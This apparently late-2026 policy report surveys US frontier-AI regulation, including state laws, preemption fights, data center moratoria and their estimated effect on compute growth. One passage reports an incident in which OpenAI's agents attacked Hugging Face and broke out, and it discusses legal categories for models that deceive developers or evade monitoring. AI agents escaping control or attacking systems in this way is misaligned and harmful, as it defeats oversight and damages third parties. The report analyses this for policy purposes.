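Opponents of regulation also fear what officials would do with the power to stop AI. The Fable suspension is their best example, since one department acted alone on evidence it didn't publish. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, and that software can't be tracked that way. A less scrupulous administration could use the same kind of letter to punish a company for its politics.

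Anthropic agrees that officials acted arbitrarily, but sees this as a reason to pass the kind of law Amodei has proposed, with a transparent process based on technical evidence. Its argument is persuasive in the case of the June letter, because the government could act without an AI law, and no law specified what officials had to prove.

A new law would give officials more power to abuse, though. The June letter rested on a doubtful reading of the export rules, so Anthropic had a reasonable chance of winning in court. It would have a much weaker case against an agency that Congress had clearly authorized to block models. Whether the law would protect companies depends on details such as deadlines, the burden of proof and quick appeals.

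### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, oppose most restrictions on AI development for reasons that have little to do with beating China. They argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took a generation. They expect hospitals, courts and banks to need time to learn where they can trust AI, however quickly the models improve.

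They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models safer, because a model often can't tell what a request is for. A persuasive email to a company's employees might be marketing or an attempt to steal their passwords, and the model has only the text to judge by. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more of the defense where the attack arrives, for example in email filters and software that detects intruders.

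This approach, which they call resilience, includes reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and helping defenders use AI. They think attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile, since a flaw in one company's model would affect nearly everyone. They favor a variety of developers, including those who publish their models' weights.

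The president's June order already contains some resilience policy. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. These measures would be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

The main objection is that some attacks move faster than society can adapt. A company can repair a server in hours, but vaccinating a country against a new engineered virus takes much longer. AI that speeds up its own development could also leave defenders less time after each new model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world testing and experience to slow this feedback loop. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which is some evidence against them, but that progress was on well-defined tasks, where they never claimed models would stop improving.

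Their view also weakens part of the economic case for speed. If businesses need decades to absorb AI, delaying the best models by a few months should cost the economy little.

### A standards body as a middle course

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that institutions set common standards for advanced AI and check that developers meet them, a course between letting companies regulate themselves and stopping development. In 2025 he described an international version with three parts. A joint research center like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would work on the final steps toward human-level AI. A monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency would look for unsafe projects, and a body like the United Nations would help decide how to use the technology.

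An American standards body could start much smaller. After Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade every plant. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a dangerous reactor if pressure from the industry fails. The utilities accepted inspection partly because they knew another accident at one plant could ruin all of them.

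AI companies have a similar reason to worry about each other's accidents. The regular meetings promised in the accord could grow into such a body if the companies agreed on shared tests and let inspectors compare their results. But they compete much more directly than utilities, which mostly had local monopolies, so they would be more reluctant to open their research to a shared inspector. They also have no regulator like the NRC to step in when a member ignores the inspectors, so a company could release a model even after the body published a bad grade for it.

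## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

The White House accord imposes no penalties, but three states have passed frontier AI laws that do. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The Trump administration has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws because it thinks they will slow American companies. These three laws probably have very little effect on the pace of development, since a developer that files the required documents can train any model it wants.

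### The stronger law that California rejected

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

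OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

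SB 53's maximum penalties are also much lower than those in SB 1047. If a company had spent $500 million on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million.

### What the three laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements cover only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), each of these large developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident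 must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, it normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It can't punish employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger.

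New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with less strict rules, much like California's. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

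Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an annual outside audit. Starting in 2028, an auditor will report whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and recommend improvements (DLA Piper (2026)). The penalties and dates for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
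|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Covers mainly | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Safety plan and shutdown ability; yearly audit | Published framework; reports on risks and incidents | Similar, plus registration | Similar, plus yearly audit |
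| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Limit on training | Safeguards had to come first | None | Registration must come first | None |

Two other California bills from the 2025–2026 session concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, proposed letting private organizations licensed by the attorney general certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Neither proposal included a waiting period or a limit on training.

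### Can a state stop a training run?

The New York law comes closest on paper. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its required share. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important details change. A company that forgot to file could therefore break the law by training a model in New York. It could fix the violation by filing the statement and paying its share, and the section doesn't require any test of the model's safety.

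A less obvious restriction in California is that large developers must follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises to halt training when a model reaches some level of danger, breaking that promise violates the law. But companies choose what to promise, and they can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for SB 53, so a company could easily promise the state less than it promises the public.

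The reporting rules in SB 53, the country's first frontier AI law, also have gaps. They might not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which led to a Senate investigation. Under the law, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. It might fit the one remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could argue that the agents broke out without deceiving anyone at the company.

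The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October relied instead on consumer protection laws, which apply to every industry. These laws let courts order a company to change its conduct, so the suits may restrict OpenAI more than SB 53 does.

### What the laws cost, and who pays

Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of the cost of complying with the three laws. It is probably low, because the largest companies were already publishing safety frameworks and long reports on new models when California passed SB 53. The law lets them put the required summaries in those reports and publish on the day of release, so it adds no waiting time.

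If a developer hired 20 people at $400,000 a year each to handle all three laws, the $8 million annual cost would be 1.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum penalties for one first violation in each state add up to $3 million, which is less than experts thought OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

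A much larger estimate comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, who projected that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

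Those assumptions look very optimistic. If the government collects about 17% of any extra output as tax, $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1% of everything the American economy would produce over the decade. Daron Acemoglu estimates that the total productivity gain from AI over ten years will be only 0.7%. For CCIA's estimate to be right, state laws would have to hold back more growth than he expects AI to produce.

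CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes", quoted in Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). But by July 2026 only three states had comprehensive frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, in which Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. A company that complies with the Illinois law has therefore done most of the work needed to comply with all three.

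The complaint is stronger for products built on AI. At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said small businesses might leave states where compliance got too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This could slow the spread of AI and slightly reduce the revenue that pays for training, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a more capable model.

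By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic, a Californian company, roughly doubled in speed shortly after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic might have gone even faster without the law, but the law seems unlikely to have slowed it much.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress first tried to override state AI laws in 2025, before any of the three frontier laws existed. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Weinberg recalls in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Amodei campaigned against the moratorium and called it "far too blunt an instrument". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

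An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes, including seven from Democrats, as the legal research group LawAI explained. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order can't do this by itself, since only Congress, a court, or an agency using power granted by Congress can displace a state law.

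Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Justice Department both sued over a 2024 Colorado law regulating AI that helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped persuade legislators, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after businesses objected.

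In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC says the agency has no such power. No court had settled the question by late November.

Political pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier law with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican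 primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### The federal bills of 2026

The first serious bipartisan proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use AI.

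In return, large developers would have faced stricter rules than any state imposes. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that they would have needed an independent audit every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California. But both these requirements and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years.

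Labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that tech companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors argue that the bill would protect people from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in July, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas.

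A waiting period or a cap on compute doesn't obviously fall into any of these areas, so a state might still be able to adopt one, unless courts read the bill broadly. The June draft would have blocked such a law much more clearly, because it covered how companies train and build models. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that consumer protection laws that apply to every industry would survive under the June draft. So lawsuits like the one the attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October could probably continue.

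In November, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan announced that her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

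### The case for one national standard

The best argument for leaving frontier AI regulation to the federal government is that companies don't train a separate model for each state. A contributor to Lawfare argues that when a state changes how a company trains its leading model, it changes the product for the whole country. If California imposed a six-month waiting period, people in Texas would have to wait too, although they had no vote on it.

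The Constitution may not prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined sows, even if they were raised in other states. The Lawfare contributor thinks that case turned on facts that don't apply to AI. One difference is that a pork producer can raise some of its pigs under California's rules and sell the rest elsewhere, while training its best model twice would be far too expensive for an AI company.

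The federal government also has weapons experts and classified intelligence that no state can match. It would be odd for 50 state offices to judge separately whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Critics of state regulation also argue that more disclosure can leave people less informed. According to Reason, the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt argued in 2025 that 50 different transparency laws could make models harder to understand. If each state defined an incident differently, readers couldn't compare incident totals across states. The three existing laws mostly avoid this problem, but future laws might not.

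In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed creating a single national standard through "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common requirements of the three state laws and then stop states from regulating the same frontier safety risks. The plan would add a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

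Khan's main objection is about timing. Congress can cancel state laws on the day it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control. If preemption came first, there might be no working rules in the meantime. She notes that officials still haven't settled which incidents companies must report under a 2022 cybersecurity law. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal ones are ready.

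### The case for a federal minimum

Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic supported all three state laws, so its position has been fairly consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on many of the basic duties but disagree about what should happen if California decides they aren't enough.

Supporters of a minimum argue that Congress is too slow to be the only regulator. Fiefia said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a three-year freeze that began in November 2023 would have lasted through the Hugging Face attack and everything Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. States can also try different rules at the same time, which helps Congress learn which ones work. For instance, Congress will be able to see whether annual audits find problems in Illinois, while California and New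 York do not require them.

A federal minimum would be harder to administer than it sounds. Suppose federal law gives companies 15 days to report any serious incident, and a state gives them 24 hours but covers only incidents that kill someone. The state's deadline is stricter but its definition is narrower, so it isn't clear whether the state law is "more protective". A judge would probably have to decide. The tech industry could also still face the variety of rules it complains about now.

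People who oppose broad preemption disagree about which powers states most need to keep. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. thezvi sees room for national rules to override state ones on deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to stay free to regulate frontier AI.

Fiefia's division makes more sense if Congress passes a strong law, since a biological attack wouldn't be confined to Utah. But Congress hasn't passed one, and he plans to reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah's next legislative session.

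## Data center moratoria

State and local governments can slow AI development even without a frontier AI law, because training needs land and a lot of electricity, and these governments can refuse both. A county board could delay a frontier model by rejecting a building permit, even if it has never discussed AI safety. In 2026 hundreds of local governments paused or banned new data centers, and the governors of New York and Texas ordered statewide pauses. So far these measures have delayed only a small share of companies' planned capacity.

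### Nearly 500 local pauses and bans

A data center moratorium is usually a temporary freeze on new applications. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, from the Denver television station Denver7, counts nearly 500 cities, towns and counties that enacted a moratorium or a ban through September 2026, including nearly 50 in New Jersey. The count comes from a database the station's reporters built. The pauses last from 90 days to, in rare cases, five years, and some have already expired.

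SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, checked more than 300 local moratoria against its records of thousands of projects. The moratoria cover areas with about 20 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity but delay only about 1.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New York's one-year pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July for the largest data centers, delays another 0.8 GW. Together, these delays affect about 2.3 GW, which is about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online nationally in 2027, or three weeks of construction.

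Many moratoria block few or no planned projects. Michigan has 45, but almost no capacity is planned in the places they cover. Guilford County, North Carolina, scheduled a hearing on a moratorium when it had no pending applications, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026). Pima County, Arizona, passed a 120-day pause that exempted the two projects residents had complained about. Brownsville, Texas, couldn't apply its moratorium to SpaceX's planned data center because the city had already removed the land from its limits.

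Local governments also risk lawsuits. In May, Hill County approved the first moratorium in Texas, then rescinded it within weeks after a developer sued for $100 million.

A moratorium's effect depends heavily on when it is adopted. A Pennsylvania township adopted its pause just before the developer NorthPoint applied for a zoning exception, which pushed local approval into 2027. Denver's one-year moratorium came too late to stop a data center already under construction beside a park, but it has delayed two more buildings on the same site. In nearby Brighton, a developer withdrew its application for an eight-building campus but hasn't said why, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust*.

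SemiAnalysis could count only projects that developers had already planned, and any such audit would miss data centers that were never proposed. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments increasingly act before anyone proposes a project. In September, even Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). The moratoria may therefore have a larger effect in 2029 than in 2027.

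### Why people oppose data centers

Electricity bills are probably the easiest complaint for companies to resolve. When a utility builds power lines and plants for a data center, it often spreads the cost over all its customers, so households can end up paying part of it. In June Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). AI companies can afford this. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1-GW data center running all year would use about $526 million of electricity. Doubling that would be a significant expense, but such a site already costs tens of billions of dollars to build and fill with chips.

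Water and noise problems depend more on the site. Brighton gets its water from aquifers in a dry region, so a large new user worries people there more than it would in a wet one. Companies can use cooling systems that need less water, though these often use more electricity. Similarly, a company that runs its own gas turbines to reduce demand on the grid adds noise and air pollution nearby.

Both sides of the moratorium debate cite jobs. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the huge campus the company is developing in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX* (Kern, 2026) cites another estimate that about 100 people would be needed to run the campus. Abilene expects about $30 million a year from the project even after a tax break, and its sales tax revenue was up 34% through May, but rents have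 risen nearly 50%.

No change to a data center can address fear of AI itself. Californian opponents worry that AI will eliminate jobs as well as use up water, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, and the conservative group Humans First has toured the country campaigning against data centers alongside activists on the left. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV (2026) found that 84% of voters see AI as a threat to American workers. A county worried mainly about electricity bills may end its moratorium once companies agree to pay, but people who want less AI have no reason to accept that deal.

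Some supporters of data centers blame foreign propaganda for the opposition to them. The Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers* cites Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to make comic strips about rising electricity bills, and an investigation by X that found 200 China-linked accounts. These accounts may have amplified the opposition, but they don't explain the Charlotte city council's 11–0 vote well.

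### Governor Abbott's pause in Texas

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of America's planned AI construction, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). A long halt there would matter far more than most local moratoria.

On August 3 Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, to audit data centers seeking connections before approving any more. His letter, Abbott (2026), gives grid stability as the main reason. He also asks about water, noise, tax breaks and who owns each project, but doesn't mention AI.

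ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on its grid, but many of those projects will never be built. In September ERCOT put only 66.4 GW in its most advanced category and left 302.2 GW out of its current study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

The day Abbott sent the letter, ERCOT stopped approving power for data centers of 75 megawatts (MW) or more and suspended its first group study of large power users. It also planned to question projects between 25 and 75 MW. But the pause didn't affect data centers already operating, as Linklaters notes. Developers could also avoid it by generating their own power or building outside ERCOT's territory, for example in El Paso, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concluded that the order was "not a moratorium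 on data center development".

Abbott closed part of that gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT finished its review. Gas-fired power plants need air pollution permits, so the order applied to projects that had avoided the grid. In October, environmental groups noticed that the agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

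The permit pause ended on November 16, after eight weeks. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, near Brownsville. SpaceX plans to run it on gas. The grid pause seems to have continued, since National Law Review found no public notice lifting it as of November 28. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the utility commission will discuss them a week later.

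It's unclear how much time anyone has lost. In August, ERCOT still planned to finish its group study by the original deadline of April 9, 2027. If it does, a project waiting for the study will have lost little time. A company with a finished building and no permission to draw power would lose much more.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, has promised her own moratorium on data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, so developers have a strong incentive to get permits before she takes office on January 19. A majority of the state senate has sponsored a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks. If the legislature passes it in the spring, Hinojosa could lift her moratorium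 within months.

She could also do more than Abbott did by stopping both grid connections and permits for on-site power from the start. An analyst who worked on SemiAnalysis's audit said on the firm's podcast that the firm would worry about a strict state moratorium that covered even off-grid projects, and gave Texas as an example.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same text in the House on June 24. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 14 cosponsors for the House bill, which was still in committee at the end of August. Neither version has become law.

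Unlike Abbott, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to slow AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, calls the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", without defining that phrase. It also covers any data center above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if nobody uses it for AI. From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrades at these sites could not "commence or proceed" until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

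- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they create union jobs without government subsidies;
- communities affected by a data center can approve or reject it.

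One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, and 41 senators could use the filibuster to keep it in place for years. Some of the conditions would be hard to meet. A data center that ran on natural gas would presumably worsen climate change, so companies would lose their quickest way to get power without waiting for a crowded grid.

The word "proceed" makes the bill much stricter than any local moratorium, because builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The ban on upgrades matters almost as much. It would probably make it illegal to replace old chips with better ones, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data center. Companies could keep training on the computers they already had.

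To keep companies from moving abroad, the bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws now, so the ban would cover close allies as well as China.

### From a refused permit to a delayed model

A company typically needs zoning approval, a building permit and a power supply before it can build a data center on a new site and install the chips to train a model. The median data center takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). If a county refuses a permit in December 2026 for land that is ready to clear, the company loses a building that would have opened around June 2028. The first model trained there might have appeared in late 2028 or early 2029, after several months of training and testing.

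If only the grid connection is the problem, the company can generate its own electricity, as SpaceX plans to do. Kern also cites a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. Generating its own electricity would help the company during a grid pause like Abbott's first order, but not if it were refused a building permit.

A company that is refused a site can also go to another state. Archie Hall, a journalist at *The Economist* who toured Michigan and Ohio, guesses that the moratoria affect where companies build more than whether they build. That seems right while most of the country remains open to data centers. If the company already has a prepared site elsewhere, the refusal may delay it by weeks. If it has to find land and apply again, it could lose a year or more.

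Moving abroad is slower and carries its own political risks. The Brockovich Report notes that a Finnish regulator recently ordered a Google subsidiary to stop building two data centers until it completes an environmental assessment. A company that trains models abroad also has to protect their weights there and comply with American export controls.

### How much less computing would companies have?

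In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the power used by leading AI clusters (groups of chips that work together) had doubled every year, while their computing performance had grown 2.5-fold a year. Performance per watt must therefore have grown about 1.25-fold a year (2.5 divided by 2.0) as chips became more efficient.

Suppose politics cut the growth in power from 2.0-fold to 1.5-fold a year while chips kept improving at the same rate. Performance would then grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.5 × 1.25), or 3.5-fold over two years instead of 6.3-fold. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, assuming that a company would otherwise double its power every year and that governments block the same share of each year's additions.

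| Share of new power blocked | Growth in power per year | Growth in performance per year | Growth in performance over two years | Delay in reaching 6.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | None |
| 6% | 1.94 | 2.4 | 5.9 | Less than 1 month |
| 25% | 1.75 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4 months |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.6 | About 6 years |

The second row is roughly what SemiAnalysis found for the moratoria in force in 2026. The third is what would happen if Texas stopped all new data centers and nobody moved elsewhere, which is unlikely. The fourth would require governments to block half of all new capacity every year. Even the last row may understate the federal bill's effect on companies, because performance at existing sites would barely grow if they couldn't upgrade their chips.

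These are delays in computing power, and the resulting delays in models would usually be shorter. A company with 3.5 units of performance instead of 6.3 could train the same model by running the cluster longer, so a 90-day run would take 160 days. The model would then be 70 days late instead of 11 months. The company could also give the training run some of the compute it uses for other things, or find more efficient methods. But with less compute it could run fewer experiments, which would slow the search for those methods.

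National figures may also overstate the effect on frontier AI. If power became scarce, companies would probably build their largest training clusters first and drop less important projects.

### Does construction under way protect progress until 2028?

Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the British bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He thinks projects planned for later years are at greater risk. Agrawal isn't an expert on computing infrastructure, but construction times give his claim some support, because a permit refused now would mostly affect models due in late 2028 or later.

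SemiAnalysis forecasts that companies will finish 38 GW of data centers in 2027. Builders are putting up structures for 22 GW of that, while the other 16 GW is mostly in site work. The data firm SynMax expects completions only in the low 20s of gigawatts, mainly because developers can't get enough electricity. Both forecasts exceed the total for 2026, which SemiAnalysis puts at less than half of its 2027 figure. The gap between the two forecasts is several times larger than the 2.3 GW delayed by moratoria. Delays were also common before most of the moratoria existed. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

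So local moratoria probably can't slow frontier AI much in 2027. Their effect in the second half of 2028 is less certain, because most data centers due to open then are not yet under construction, and companies will soon need permission to build them.

Agrawal's claim is also weaker against governments that control later steps. ERCOT's pause applied to permission to draw power, which a finished data center still needs. The pause doesn't seem to have stopped Stargate's campus in Abilene, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. The federal bill would not protect unfinished projects, and it could delay models due in 2027.

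### Effects on ordinary users

People use the same kinds of data centers to train frontier models and to run chatbots, hospital software and video sites. Because a moratorium restricts all of these uses, critics object that it would hurt ordinary users as much as frontier research.

A moratorium could easily hurt customers and safety research more than the training of new models, because a company short of compute decides for itself what to cut. The company might protect the training of its next model, since falling behind a rival could hurt it more than annoying some customers. It would then raise prices or limit use of its existing models, and universities and small businesses would be among the first to drop out. It might also cut safety research, which brings in less money than training new models or selling access to existing ones. The AI Futures Project's proposed compute minimums would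 instead protect customers and safety research.

The objection that a moratorium also slows ordinary use of AI matters less if the aim is to protect neighbors. A data center that runs models for ordinary users uses as much power and water as one of the same size that trains a frontier model, so a county has no reason to treat them differently. The objection also matters less to Sanders, who wants to limit job losses from AI as well as the risk of losing control of it. Companies replace workers by using models, so he partly intends to slow ordinary use.

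## The 2026 midterm elections and what Congress can pass

Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas was part of a Democratic landslide. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. By December 3 they had 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The Senate figure includes independents such as Bernie Sanders who side with them. Republicans had 173 House seats and were likely to win the last two, in Louisiana runoffs on December 12.

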